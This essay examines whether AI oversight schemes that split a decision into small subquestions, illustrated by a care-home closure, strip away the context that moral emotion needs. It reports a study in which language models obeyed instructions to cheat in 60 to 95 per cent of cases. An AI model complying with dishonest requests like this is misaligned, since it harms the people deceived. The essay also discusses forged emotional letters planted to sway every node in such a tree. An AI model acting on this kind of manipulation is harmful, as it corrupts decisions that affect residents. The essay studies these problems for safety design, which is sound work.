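In some experiments, making a question concrete changes people's answers a great deal. In a famous 2007 study, the philosophers Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe asked people to imagine a universe in which everything that happens, including every human decision, is completely caused by what happened before it. One group was asked whether anyone in that universe could be fully morally responsible for their actions, and 86 per cent said no. Another group read about Bill, who lives in that universe and kills his wife and three children to be with his secretary, and 72 per cent said that he was fully morally responsible.

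Nichols and Knobe suspected that emotion was largely the cause. Bill's crime makes people angry, and the anger may lead them to hold him responsible despite what they would say in a calmer moment. To test this, they compared two concrete cases in the same universe. They found that 64 per cent of participants thought a man who raped a stranger could be fully responsible, but only 23 per cent thought this of a man who cheated on his taxes.

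This supports their explanation, but other researchers dispute it. Rape differs from tax fraud in many ways besides how angry it makes people. A meta-analysis by Adam Feltz and Florian Cova (2014) concluded that emotional reactions have little influence on such judgements. People may treat Bill as responsible because they find it easier to think about one man's choices than about a whole universe. They may also stop paying attention to the unusual universe once they know about the murders.

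Bill's story also adds victims, a motive and a plan that are missing from the general question, so the comparison changes both the wording and the context. A fairer comparison would describe the same crime in general terms, perhaps as "a man who kills his family to begin a new relationship". Most people would probably still find that appalling.

The care-home tree could produce a similar reversal. The top node might agree that a county may close a home if there are suitable places elsewhere, then refuse when it learns about Ruth and Joan. It may have changed its mind because it learned that a place elsewhere would not be suitable for Joan unless somebody there could understand her. It could reach that conclusion without any emotion, so the reversal alone would not show that the abstract question had removed the node's compassion.

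### How much abstraction alone can explain

The best estimate is that mild abstraction, such as leaving out names and personal details but keeping the important facts, has almost no effect on moral feeling. A generous upper estimate is a tenth of a standard deviation, the effect reported in the 2016 meta-analysis, although that effect was on helping rather than feeling. If compassion ratings on a 10-point scale have a standard deviation of 2, an effect of that size would lower the average by about 0.2 points. If councillors who read the whole file average 6 and nodes average 3, it would explain about a fifteenth of the gap.

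None of these experiments tested the much heavier abstraction found in official reports. "A sick child will die without this drug" is general, but it still describes a child and a death. "Closure may have adverse effects on service-user wellbeing" requires the reader to imagine what those effects are and whom they would hurt, which a hurried node may not do. The effect of such wording could be much larger than 0.2 points, but only an experiment that uses it could measure this.

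Still, sentences like that one usually leave out facts too, and it is often easy to add them back without making the wording particular. C could have told the top node, "One woman who cannot speak would lose the friend who understands her gestures." This sentence has no names and takes about three seconds to read.

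## What is left out when a subquestion stands alone

The sentence about the woman who cannot speak would give the top node somebody to feel sorry for. A reader can often picture the person behind a general phrase, but most nodes in the care-home tree get text that doesn't mention such a person at all. More time wouldn't help these nodes. Node B, for example, could not learn that Joan exists from its two pages of vacancies, however long it studied them.

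### What a reader must know in order to feel

*Seeing others suffer and enjoying it?* divides appraisal into two stages. People first judge whether an event deserves attention and matters to them, and they evaluate it closely only if they decide it does. Most people reading a list of vacancies would probably not get past the first stage.

*Solicitude* summarises the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's conditions for compassion, which resemble those of Goetz and colleagues but also require a belief that the suffering is serious and that something similar could happen to oneself. Node C's answer, "distress for some months, then recovery in most cases", makes the suffering sound moderate and gives readers little to connect with their own lives. That connection may matter, since *Epidemiology of compassion*, a literature review, found six studies of similarity between sufferer and observer, and in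 all six greater similarity went with more compassion. A passing remark in Ruth's letter about a job she once had might be what moves a particular reader.

Anger also usually requires someone to blame. In *Cognitive Appraisals Affect Both Embodiment of Thermal Sensation and Its Mapping*, people who held another person responsible for the temperature around them tended to report anger or dislike, while those who attributed it to circumstances were more likely to feel frustrated, resigned, anxious or indifferent. They were reacting to their own discomfort, so this is only indirect evidence about anger on a stranger's behalf.

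Showing a node the culprit but not the victim would be a poor substitute for showing it both. In an experiment in *The behavioral and neural basis of empathic blame*, people rated their empathy and compassion for both parties in stories about harm. They felt more for the victim in every condition, though they had some sympathy for people who caused harm by accident.

A fragment can also prompt the wrong emotion. According to *Testing the impact of interpersonal regulatory fit on empathy*, observers feel empathy when they appraise a situation as the person in it does, and otherwise feel some other emotion or very little. For example, B may well be pleased to find 43 vacancies for 40 people.

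One objection is that people fill in what is missing. The psychologist Kurt Gray and colleagues developed the theory of dyadic morality, which holds that we understand wrongdoing through a template of an intentional agent and a suffering victim, and that when we see one we tend to look for the other. *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)* criticises this template as too rigid, because how people categorise things varies so much with context. Even if Gray and colleagues are right, a reader needs a victim or an agent to start from, and B has neither.

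### Where Ruth drops out of the tree

The table shows what each node could learn from its question and its material.

| Node | Who might suffer | What harm | Who would cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nobody | None | Nobody |
| B | 40 residents who need places | None | Nobody |
| C1 | Residents, as cases | Some months of distress | Nobody |
| C2 | Ruth and Joan | Their separation, and Joan's loss of the person who understands her | The county |
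| C | "Most residents" | Some months of distress | Nobody |
| D | Residents whom the county must consult | None | The county, if it breaks the rules |
| Top node | "Most residents" | Some months of distress | The county, if it closes the home |

Only C2 has everything compassion and anger require. A, B and D never receive the letters. C receives 12 words about them, which C2 condensed from 2,400, and the top node receives even less.

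Some facts are lost before anybody can summarise them, because the nodes at the bottom of the tree read only 21 of the file's 60 pages between them and nobody reads the other 39. If the promise of a home for life and the memo about closing it are both in those 39 pages, nobody can connect them. Sending one page to A and the other to D would not help, because neither would see both.

Missing context also affects what a node looks for. If B had known about Ruth and Joan, it could have checked whether any home had two places, and it might have found that none did. No other node could have discovered that reason for concern.

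### Why designers withhold context on purpose

Some of the omission is deliberate. In October 2016, Christiano proposed security amplification, which means making a group that is harder to corrupt than any of its members. He worried about inputs that could make a well-meaning person stop cooperating, such as a threat, a trick, or an argument far more convincing than it should be. Adding more copies of the person doesn't help, because an argument that corrupts one copy will corrupt the others too.

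Christiano's solution was to keep every input simple. If only inputs above a certain complexity can corrupt a person, and the group can break every question into pieces simpler than that, then no copy of the person ever sees a corrupting input. For example, he imagined a person who malfunctions on reading the phrase "not playing solitaire". One copy could look at "not", another at "playing" and another at "solitaire". Each would answer questions about its own word, and other copies would use the answers to work out what the sentence meant without reading the phrase. Christiano later concluded that this technique could not work on its own, though he still thought the general approach plausible.

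To define simplicity, he imagined a process that generates questions at random. If µ(Q) is the probability that it produces question Q, then the complexity of Q in bits is

k(Q) = −log₂ µ(Q)

A question that comes up once in 1,024 tries has a complexity of 10 bits. Half the time, the process first generates a question and then picks one of its N subquestions. A subquestion Q′ can therefore arise from any of the questions that might lead to it. If these are Q₁, Q₂ and so on, then

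µ(Q′) ≥ [µ(Q₁) + µ(Q₂) + …] / 2N

Q′ is certain to be simpler than the question it actually came from if that question supplies less than 1/(2N) of the sum in brackets. With N = 16 subquestions, the limit is 1/32, so someone who sees only the subquestion must have less than a 1 in 32 chance of guessing the original question. Since log₂ 32 = 5, each subquestion must leave out about 5 bits of information about the original.

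Christiano expected to find a better definition, but this one requires that context be missing. B meets this requirement if its question about places for 40 people could just as easily have come from a fire, a flood, a failed inspection or dozens of other events.

The separate cap of 10⁸ possible inputs allows about 27 bits in all. Christiano chose it by estimating how many inputs people could test. Someone who writes a question every 30 seconds for 40 hours a week produces about 200,000 a year, so ten people produce 2 million. He thought they might find dangerous questions 10 to 1,000 times as often by deliberately looking for them as by chance, so a search equivalent to 100 million random questions seemed feasible.

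Christiano did not discuss cases like Ruth's, but the arithmetic suggests that these limits would have very different effects on her letter. If 32 counties were equally likely to be considering such a closure, removing the county's name would be about enough to drop 5 bits, and a node could still read everything about Ruth and Joan.

The cap is far stricter. It is about 27 bits, or ten words of ordinary English, so Ruth's 400-word letter is 40 times too long. Even a set of 10³⁰ inputs, which Christiano thought probably unsafe, would allow only about a tenth of the letter. The whole file is roughly 64,000 bits. A tree that dropped only 5 bits at each split would need more than 12,000 layers to bring the file under the cap, so any practical tree has to discard much more at each split.

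A subquestion can still mention a person and a harm within the length cap. For example, "She'd lose the only friend who understands her. How bad?" is ten words long.

A harder problem is that strong feeling can look like a security failure. Christiano's examples of possible attacks include a question that exploits a faulty intuition, such as a thought experiment about simulations and torture that makes a person very upset and leads them to answer irrationally. A node that read Ruth's letter and then refused to consider the 1.2 million at all might look much the same to a designer.

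### The translator who never sees the sentence

Dai suggested translation as an ability that people lose when they have to work in small pieces. A translator has learned from a great many sentences but cannot state most of that knowledge, and can use it only by reading a sentence and translating it.

Christiano accepted the example and proposed to split the task anyway. No translator would see the whole sentence, so the quality would fall. After enough rounds of splitting, the system might contain no knowledge of French and could only suggest that the user consult a dictionary. He called a person given such a small piece of the task an "impoverished overseer", who could respond only to the billion most common questions. He thought this might be acceptable if large groups of these overseers could still learn what they needed from outside sources, including human experts.

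Christiano also sketched how a tree might interpret a subtly ambiguous sentence Dai had chosen, about undisciplined children who couldn't sit still. The tree would divide the sentence into two phrases, list plausible meanings for each and check which combinations made sense. This produced the obvious reading, but Christiano admitted that the tree would have to go much deeper to find the other one.

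Dai thought the damage would extend beyond translation. Understanding a request and knowing what would really help the person who made it also depend on knowledge people cannot put into words. Overseers who had only small pieces of this knowledge would take requests too literally and misread ambiguous ones without noticing. Outside experts would not solve the problem, because long exchanges could corrupt the expert and short ones would not convey enough.

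Compassion may be similar. Few people could write down the rule by which a letter moves them, and the usual way to find out whether one will is to show it to them. A tree that processed Ruth's letter a few words at a time might list every fact in it without anyone reacting to the letter. The tree could instead consult outside readers, as Christiano suggested for translation. The top node might then learn that the letter upset nine out of ten readers. This would be useful, but the node would be taking account of other people's compassion without feeling any itself.

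### Judges who saw one step of an argument

In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) tested whether people who each see one piece of an argument can together tell whether its conclusion is true. An expert read a whole film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert supported the claim with smaller claims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations as evidence against it. Each judge saw a single step, such as one of the smaller claims with its quotations, and estimated how likely it was to be true. The main claim passed only if every step did.

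Ought analysed 49 of these arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. With the best settings for combining the judges' estimates, the procedure was right 69 per cent of the time. It accepted only one false claim but rejected 14 of the 24 true ones. Ought picked those settings after seeing the results, and a different choice lowered accuracy to 55 per cent.

Many of the mistakes came from missing context. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the activists "rich kids" and "brats", which sounds like teenagers, but other parts of the review made clear that they were immature adults, one of them a college graduate. In cases like this, a judge who saw only the quotation would give the claim a probability above 0.6, while someone who had read the whole review would put it below 0.1. The evidence against the claim could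 be scattered across 5,000 characters, and a quotation could hold only about 200.

Another review described a decent woman who deals with a racist at work, gets stuck in traffic behind a truck pouring out smoke, and has the plot of her novel spoiled by a stranger in a bar. Ought points out that no single sentence conveys much about whether the film is good, although the paragraph as a whole is favourable. Sympathy for the woman probably also depends on reading the incidents together. Three judges who each read about one incident might feel nothing, even if someone who read about all three would feel sorry for her. Ought expected larger trees to work better on such passages, but had not yet tried them.

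### Summaries of summaries

OpenAI ran into similar problems when it used a model to summarise novels. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3, which could process only about 1,500 words at a time. The model summarised short passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on until it had one summary of the whole book. Each step generally shortened the text by a factor of 5 to 10.

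People who had read the books gave more than 5 per cent of the best model's summaries a score of 6 out of 7. On average, though, the summaries were much worse than human ones and often read like lists of events. They also scored lower than the summaries from any individual step, because errors built up from one step to the next.

In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the heroine for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model's summary reported a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues had given the model its summaries of earlier passages as context, which helped but did not prevent every such error. A reader of the summary would presumably react emotionally to the proposal, so the missing context would have created an emotion with no basis in the book.

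They also identified a loss that is harder to fix. An author may build up love or resentment through small details spread over many chapters. Each is too minor for a chapter summary, so a major theme can vanish even if every summary is reasonable. Ruth's 23 years of breakfasts could vanish from a care file in the same way if each year's notes recorded only that she had eaten well.

C2 shortened its letters by a factor of 200, far more than OpenAI's model would have. At a factor of 5 to 10, its answer would have been 240 to 480 words long, with plenty of room to mention Joan. C could then have passed on 24 to 96 words about the letters. A designer who wants to keep more context without showing anyone the whole file could therefore start by allowing longer answers.

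Wu and colleagues had to cut up the books because GPT-3 could take only a small input. A model in late 2026 can read the whole care-home file at once, so a tree of such models would lose context mainly because its designers chose to withhold it. Missing context is still a problem for newer models. *The Moralization Corpus* (2025) reports tests of whether models can recognise passages in which a writer uses moral values to support a demand, and missing context hampered nearly all the models to a similar extent. In one set of 51 unrecognised demands, 43 were implicit. Ruth's demand is implicit too: she asks who will sit with Joan, but she means that the county should not separate them.

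### What added context does to models' judgements

*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) tested 22 language models on short dilemmas and on versions with a few words added or changed. In one dilemma, a gang has taken hostages and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. Variations spelled out the benefit of breaking the moral rule, described the victims' suffering vividly, or turned strangers into the reader's own family. Most changes made a model 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to choose the action that broke the rule.

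They also surveyed 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas. People's choices shifted by 12 points when the victims were family, by 10.5 when the suffering was vivid and by 8 when the benefit was explicit. Most models reacted more to the explicit benefit than to the other changes. Models that agreed with people about the original dilemmas did not necessarily react to the changes as people did. A designer who tested a model only on bare subquestions would therefore not learn whether Ruth's letter would affect it as it affects human readers.

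Sauter and Schirmer recorded which actions people and models chose, not what they felt. People might decide they owe more to their families without being more upset.

Sauter and Schirmer's experiment did not include morally irrelevant details for comparison. Zhang (2026) tested such details in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, using 60 emotional images and stories that had no moral bearing on the situation a model was judging. Adding them could shift models' judgements by more than 30 per cent, even when the right answer was clear. Some of the effect of vivid suffering in Sauter and Schirmer's dilemmas may therefore come from its emotional tone, whether or not the suffering is morally relevant.

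### Sending everyone the whole file

Designers could restore the missing context by giving every node the whole file. B would then know to look for two places in the same home, and any node could connect the county's promise with the memo. Seven people would need a total of 700 minutes, or nearly 12 hours, to read the file, but models would need little time.

But if every node has the file, anyone who can add a page to it could appeal to all of them. Suppose the owner of a rival home wants the residents' fees and slips in a heartbreaking letter from an invented resident about cruelty by the staff. In the original tree, only C2 would read the letter, and C would receive at most a few words about it. With the shared file, all seven nodes would read it. Because they are copies of the same person or model, they would probably react alike, so their agreement would be no evidence that the letter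 is genuine. Zhang's results suggest that such an appeal might work on models even if it were irrelevant to the decision.

Removing emotional passages would not solve this, since Ruth's letter could be just as moving as the forgery. Making the nodes less sensitive would not solve it either, because it would weaken their response to Ruth as well as to the impostor. Sauter and Schirmer could turn a small model's response to vivid suffering up or down by altering its internal activity, but this lowered its scores on tests of general ability by 1 to 3 points.

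However, withholding context also creates security risks. A reader of the whole file could notice that the invented resident is not on the list of 40, but C2 has only the letters. The false claims in Ought's experiment relied on genuine quotations, and judges accepted nine of the 25 under one of the less strict settings. Short inputs rule out long manipulative arguments, but they make it easier to mislead someone with a true sentence taken out of context.

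### One trusted reader, and other compromises

The scheme could let one trusted person at the top node read the whole file as well as the other nodes' answers, while the other nodes still worked from fragments. This would take 100 minutes, so the top node would need a longer budget than 15 minutes. The person weighing Ruth's interests against the money would then know about her.

It would also give an attacker a single target, the person who makes the final decision. The designer could reduce this risk by letting the reader send a decision back with questions but not make it. A forged letter might then cause a delay but could not close the home on its own. This arrangement works for 60 pages but would not work for the very large problems that amplification was meant for, since one person would need about 14 years of full-time reading to finish a million-page file.

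For larger files, each node could add a line to its answer saying who would suffer most, what would happen to them and who would cause it. Writing the line in the node's own words would make an attacker's phrasing less likely to reach the top. Such a line could even fit under Christiano's cap as a form with three blanks. With 464 permitted entries for each blank, the form has 464³ possible versions, just under 10⁸. The top node might read "adult who cannot speak; loses her only interpreter; county council". So bare a line probably wouldn't move many people, but the top node would at least know that there was somebody to ask about.

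Christiano also suggested handling an intuition that might be unreliable by varying the details of the case, comparing people's reactions to similar cases, and treating a strong reaction as evidence without letting it settle the matter. Several readers could each receive a version of Ruth's letter with a different age or sex, or with a hostel in place of the care home. The top node would have good reason to take the reaction seriously if nearly every version troubled its reader, but if only one did, something peculiar to that version might be responsible. A well-written forgery would also pass this test, so somebody would still have to check that Ruth and Joan exist.

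## Distance from the people affected and divided responsibility

Even if C2 reads the whole of Ruth's letter and somebody has checked that it is genuine, C2 isn't in the same position as a councillor. A councillor can visit the home and watch Ruth and Joan at breakfast, has a vote on the closure, and may run into Ruth at the shops afterwards. C2 sees only text, supplies one of seven answers, and may have to give it on a form. These conditions usually occur alongside short time limits and isolated questions, so a designer who found that nodes felt little might blame the time limit or the missing facts when neither was the cause.

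### Hitchens and waterboarding

In the 2018 discussion where Dai and Slepnev disagreed about gut feeling, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah worried that people who reason about a situation from afar will misjudge it. His example was the journalist Christopher Hitchens, who, as the story goes, thought waterboarding was an acceptable way to interrogate prisoners until he underwent it himself. The blogger Shah quoted found this puzzling. Hitchens must have known beforehand that waterboarding was very unpleasant, since that is why interrogators use it, yet he seems to have learned something that descriptions had not taught him.

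The story that Christopher Hitchens changed his mind about waterboarding rests on thin evidence. *Did Christopher Hitchens change his mind about waterboarding* describes a search for proof that he had ever defended the practice, which found no plain statement by him, only some suggestive phrases in his articles and the word of one acquaintance. It concludes that the story is probably true, though Hitchens may have held the earlier view with less conviction than people say. His later view is clear from Reason's *Christopher Hitchens Tortured (Seriously)*, which quotes him as concluding that if waterboarding isn't torture, there is no such thing as torture.

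The critic Leon Wieseltier objected, in a passage quoted in *Waterboarding and the Waverly Inn* (Harper's, 2008), that moral understanding does not come through the senses. He thought ordinary imagination was enough, and that judges had ruled on such practices without trying them. He may well be right about judgement, but Hitchens also reported a change in feeling. Hitchens said in an interview that he now sympathised a good deal more, because he felt a slight panic whenever he was out of breath. By his own account the experience had been very brief, but this does not seem to have limited what he felt.

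Hitchens experienced what the victims had, which is far more than seeing them, and no councillor can find out in an afternoon what it is like to be Joan. Shah also took back his conclusion that people on the spot are more trustworthy, after Christiano pointed out that idealised people could choose whatever experiences they thought would improve their views. A node that reads text for 15 minutes can't choose its experiences that way, but a designer could let it ask for a recording of Ruth and Joan at breakfast.

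### Content moderators

Content moderators, who decide whether posts break a platform's rules, have much less time for each decision than a node would. The news site Coda Story describes a moderator in Kenya who had 60 to 70 seconds for each photo or video and reviewed hundreds in an eight-hour shift. *The human cost of keeping social media clean* (Odongo, 2026) draws on court records about Samasource, a contractor that moderated Facebook posts in Nairobi. According to those records, the limit was 70 seconds at first and 50 seconds later. A node with 15 minutes has 18 times as long as the 50-second limit allowed.

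The work still seems to have harmed the moderators. Ian Kanyanya, the head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital, assessed 144 of the 185 moderators in a legal claim against Samasource and Facebook's owner, Meta. Stockwell (2024) reports in *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say* that Kanyanya classed 81 per cent of them as having severe post-traumatic stress disorder. Odongo adds that their symptoms had lasted for at least a year after they left the job.

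These moderators had volunteered for assessment and were suing for damages, so 81 per cent is not an estimate of the rate among moderators in general. Even so, the diagnoses are hard to reconcile with the idea that 50 seconds is too short for a strong emotion to begin.

They are weaker evidence about compassion. A moderator may be horrified by a video without feeling sorry for the person in it, and the job itself may reduce compassion. Faith Nafula Atsango, a counselling psychologist, told Odongo that people who suppress their emotional responses day after day eventually forget how to feel. One moderator said he had become "just a machine doing tasks every 50 seconds". Human nodes who answered subquestions for whole shifts might also become numb, but strain would not build up in a model that starts each subquestion afresh.

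The Kenyan moderators saw pictures and videos, whereas nodes read text, but text can be upsetting too. In Cook and Cai's *Awe Versus Aww* (2022), more than 300 experienced moderators judged 200 invented, text-only posts. The longer the moderators had done such work, the stronger their negative experience. The experiment didn't compare text with pictures, so it doesn't show how much worse images would have been.

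### Blurred and grey images

To find out what seeing adds, a researcher has to vary only how much people see. The closest experiments tested tools meant to protect moderators. In *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier* (Das, Dang and Lease, 2020), online workers each sorted nine images from the same set of 180 into sexual, violent or safe, and all answered the same questions about them. Some saw the images clearly, some saw them with a fixed blur, and others could remove the blur themselves, for instance by moving the mouse over part of the picture.

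A strong fixed blur lowered accuracy by 27 percentage points, so it hid useful details as well as gore. People who could remove the blur were about as accurate as those who saw clear images, took about as long in most versions, and reported less emotional impact. This benefit may have come from having control, since people who could adjust the blur with a slider were in a better mood than those who saw clear images, but people with a fixed blur were not.

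Psychologists in Australia separated visual detail from knowledge of what was happening more carefully in an experiment published in 2026. They showed 309 people the same 32 images in colour, in grey or blurred, with the same instructions. Beforehand, they adjusted the blur so that people could still tell what was happening. Neither blurring nor greying reduced anxiety, bad mood or unwanted memories of the images. The researchers suggest that participants may have imagined the missing details. In a second experiment, 365 people could choose the format, and this didn't help either.

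Other results are mixed. In *Mitigating Viewer Impact from Disturbing Imagery using AI Filters* (2023), blurring part of an image reduced negative feelings by about a quarter on average. A filter that made images look like paintings disturbed some viewers more, and a few compared the result to unsettling art. In *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact in Content Moderation Workers*, Ramakrishnan (2019) tested grey and blurred images on professional moderators during their normal work. Grey images increased the moderators' positive feelings and blurred ones reduced them, but neither changed their negative feelings. The people and workplace were the same across conditions, but the images probably weren't, because the moderators were working through a live queue.

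On this evidence, losing visual detail has little effect on people who still understand what happened, which is mildly reassuring about nodes that read full descriptions. However, everyone in these experiments saw some kind of picture rather than reading a description, and the researchers measured distress and mood. Someone who saw Joan's face fall as Ruth packed might feel a compassion that the same facts in writing would not produce, and no blurring experiment has tested that.

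### Milgram's variations

Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of 1961 and 1962 varied both distance and responsibility. An experimenter told each participant to act as a teacher and give a learner stronger and stronger electric shocks for wrong answers, up to 450 volts. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, collected the results and numbered the conditions in the order in which Milgram ran them. These are the ones closest to the situation of a node:

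| No. | Condition | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Learner in another room, does not cry out | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| 2 | Learner in another room, cries out | 25 of 40 (63%) |
| 3 | Learner in the same room | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| 4 | Participant holds the learner's hand on the shock plate | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| 7 | Two other teachers refuse to go on | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| 9 | Two other teachers urge the participant to obey | 29 of 40 (73%) |
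| 13 | Participant reads out the questions and another teacher gives the shocks | 37 of 40 (93%) |
| 24 | Learner is a friend or relative | 3 of 20 (15%) |

Obedience fell as the learner came closer. Hearing the learner's cries through the wall made almost no difference, but having the learner in the room reduced obedience substantially. The drop in condition 4 may have a cause besides closeness, since the participant also had to use force on the learner's hand.

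Condition 13 is the best match for a node. The participant could hear the learner and knew about the shocks as well as in condition 2, but somebody else pressed the switch. Nearly everyone continued to the end. A willing colleague's example may explain part of this, but probably not all, because fewer people obeyed in condition 9, where two colleagues urged them on. Like the participant in condition 13, C2 only assists. It reads the letters, and another node decides what to do about them.

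Milgram later explained obedience by an "agentic state", in which people see themselves as instruments of an authority and stop feeling responsible for what they do. Many psychologists no longer accept this explanation, though it would fit an unfeeling node well. *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication* calls it increasingly unconvincing. *Shock Treatment* argues that Milgram's own findings count against it, and that Nazi officials such as Adolf Eichmann, once the favourite example of the agentic state, knew exactly what they were doing and believed in it.

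The data also have problems. Haslam and colleagues note that many participants seem to have doubted that the shocks were real, and that the experimenter often departed from his script to press people to continue. Milgram added conditions as he went along, with only 20 or 40 people in each.

Above all, whether people obey doesn't show what they feel. In condition 13, 93 per cent of assistants obeyed, but they could have felt any amount of pity while doing so.

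### Acting under orders

More recent experiments have measured people's brain activity when they hurt someone on another person's orders. In *Obeying orders reduces vicarious brain activation towards victims' pain* (2020), participants gave another person real, painful shocks, sometimes by free choice and sometimes on the experimenter's orders. They knew that the shocks were equally strong in both cases but rated them as less painful when they were following orders. They also felt less responsible, and patterns of brain activity linked to empathy and guilt were weaker.

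The victim, the shock and the view of it were the same throughout, so neither distance nor missing facts can explain the difference. It seems that being told what to do can reduce a person's response to suffering even when they can see it. A node also follows instructions, but it is told to answer a question, not to hurt Ruth, so the effect on nodes could be much smaller.

Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues (2022), in *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*, scanned the brains of participants as they sent orders to someone else, who pressed the button that shocked the victim. Participants decided whether to order a shock when they were commanders, and passed on the experimenter's decision when they were intermediaries. In both roles they earned five euro cents for each shock and watched the victim's hand twitch on live video.

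Participants felt 56 per cent responsible as intermediaries and 81 or 82 per cent as commanders, but their brain responses to the victim's pain did not reliably differ between the two roles. The experiment had only 23 usable scans, so it could have missed any difference that wasn't very large. Caspar and colleagues also compared the intermediaries with people in an earlier experiment who had chosen freely and pressed the button themselves. The intermediaries responded less to the victim's pain, though a comparison between separate groups is less reliable.

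If these results carry over, a node could still feel compassion after losing its guilt. Despite their low status in the chain, 10 of the 40 people Caspar and colleagues recruited refused to pass on at least some of the orders to give a shock.

### Delegating to a machine

The top node has a different temptation. It can set a goal and let the rest of the tree work out the unpleasant details. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested something similar with a game in which people saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point they reported. In the first experiment, 597 Americans either reported the rolls themselves or had a simple program do it:

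| How the person reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported them personally | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each number on the die | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the program | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Everyone saw the same ten rolls, so missing facts cannot explain the decline. Köbis and colleagues think that vague instructions let people profit from cheating without having to tell the machine to cheat. The 15 per cent figure slightly understates honesty, because only the most accurate of the dial's seven settings counted as honest. But the overall pattern held when the researchers analysed the reported numbers instead.

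In later experiments, people wrote instructions in ordinary language for a human or a language model to carry out. Human agents obeyed between 25 and 40 per cent of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, although refusing cost them money. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, obeyed between 60 and 95 per cent. An explicit ban on the specific kind of cheating, added at the end of the instructions, reduced the models' compliance more than a general reminder about honesty did. Newer models may behave differently.

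Köbis and colleagues also asked participants about their moral emotions but could not clearly interpret the answers. People who turned the dial towards profit may have felt less guilty than people who lied personally, or they may have expected to feel guilty and used the dial to avoid it. For the care home, it is safer to make the top node spell out the intended outcome. An instruction such as "Find the cheapest lawful way to house these residents" lets a node separate Ruth and Joan without anyone having proposed it. A person would find it much harder to write "Move Joan to a home where nobody understands her".

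### The worker, the table and the manual

The kind of job a node has also affects what it feels and whether anyone else hears about it. William Saunders, an AI safety researcher, described three ways to picture the person in HCH.

In the first, the node is Bob, a hired worker who reads a question in ordinary language, thinks briefly and replies in his own words. If Ruth's letter reaches Bob, it can move him, and he can say so.

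In the second case, the node is a lookup table, which low bandwidth makes possible. A team led by a researcher named Alice fills it with 100 million questions, each with the subquestions to ask and some simple code that combines the answers. When a question arrives, no person is there to feel anything. Any compassion in the answer comes from what Alice's team felt when they wrote the entry, so their time budget is the one that matters. At one entry every 30 seconds, the table would take one person about 500 years of full-time work, so the team would be strongly tempted to hurry.

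In the third, Bob returns with a manual of rules that Alice's team has written for dividing questions, and the team checks how well he applies them. If one rule is to count the letters that ask for the home to stay open and report the total, he will write the same number as a colleague who feels nothing, even if he is very sorry for Ruth. After some months he may skim for the count and no longer take in the sentence about Joan, so that he stops feeling the emotion he once felt but didn't report. Having a whole day for each letter would not change his answer, because the rule requires only a total.

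*Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* reports, from a Milgram-style experiment, that people who taught the learner could be less obedient than those who only examined him. Bob, with his manual, is more like the examiner.

Saunders thought the table and the manual were better reasons to trust HCH than the hired worker was, because safety researchers would have prepared them carefully. Dai replied that the researchers would then have to notice and solve every problem in advance, which amplification was supposed to make unnecessary. Saunders partly agreed, but said that a person with a manual can still catch some mistakes, and that a table could include a thousand extra questions to check for problems. One of these might be whether a decision would separate someone from the only person who understands her, but Alice's team would have to think of that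 question before they had heard of Joan.

A numerical answer can hide a serious harm even from a node that looks for it. Suppose C2 rates the average harm to residents from 0 to 100. It gives Joan a 90 because she would lose her interpreter, and the other 39 residents a 30 each, so the average is 31.5. If C2 had felt nothing and also given Joan a 30, the average would have been 30. C2's compassion changes the answer by only 1.5 points, which the top node would take for noise.

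### A channel for objections

A designer could let every node attach an objection to its answer, whatever format the answer takes. Bob would still report his total, but he could add that the closure would leave a woman with nobody who understands her. The Kenyan moderators seem to have had no such option. Odongo reports that they had no transparent process for raising concerns about safety at work.

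An objection may also encourage others. In Milgram's condition 7, obedience fell from 63 to 10 per cent when two colleagues refused to continue. If C2 objected, node C might re-examine an answer that it would otherwise have passed upward without thinking. A node that knows it can object may also feel more responsible for what happens, although none of the experiments described here tested this.

The drawback is false alarms. Suppose a large tree has 10,000 subquestions, of which 20 involve a serious wrong. Nodes object to 80 per cent of these and to 2 per cent of the rest. That produces 16 sound objections and about 200 mistaken ones, so only about 7 per cent of the objections deserve action. A top node that received every objection would soon start to ignore them.

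A second reader could check each objection before it went any further. If this reader upheld 80 per cent of the sound objections and 10 per cent of the others, about 13 sound and 20 unsound ones would remain, and 39 per cent of those would deserve action. However, three sound objections would never reach the top. The second reader should be a different person or model, not a copy of the node that objected.

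Even a good channel for objections works only if nodes have something to object to. B never learns that Joan exists, so its silence isn't evidence that the closure is harmless. C2 might also stay silent because it assumes that C has seen the letters and will speak up. The designer could prevent this by telling C2 that nobody above it will read Ruth's words.

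## How to tell the effect of time from the effect of context

When people read the same text, a deadline seems to change little about what they feel. The best argument for still blaming a short time budget is that it usually changes the text, because it forces narrow questions that leave Ruth out. On this view, the budget removes moral emotion indirectly, by removing context.

Reading speed shows how far the objection goes. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults read English non-fiction silently at an average of 238 words a minute. At a rounded 240, a node that does nothing but read gets this far into the care-home file:

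| Time budget | Most it can read | Share of the 24,000-word file |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 480 words | 2% |
| 15 minutes | 3,600 words | 15% |
| 30 minutes | 7,200 words | 30% |
| 100 minutes | 24,000 words | All of it |
| 8 hours | 115,200 words | All of it, nearly five times |

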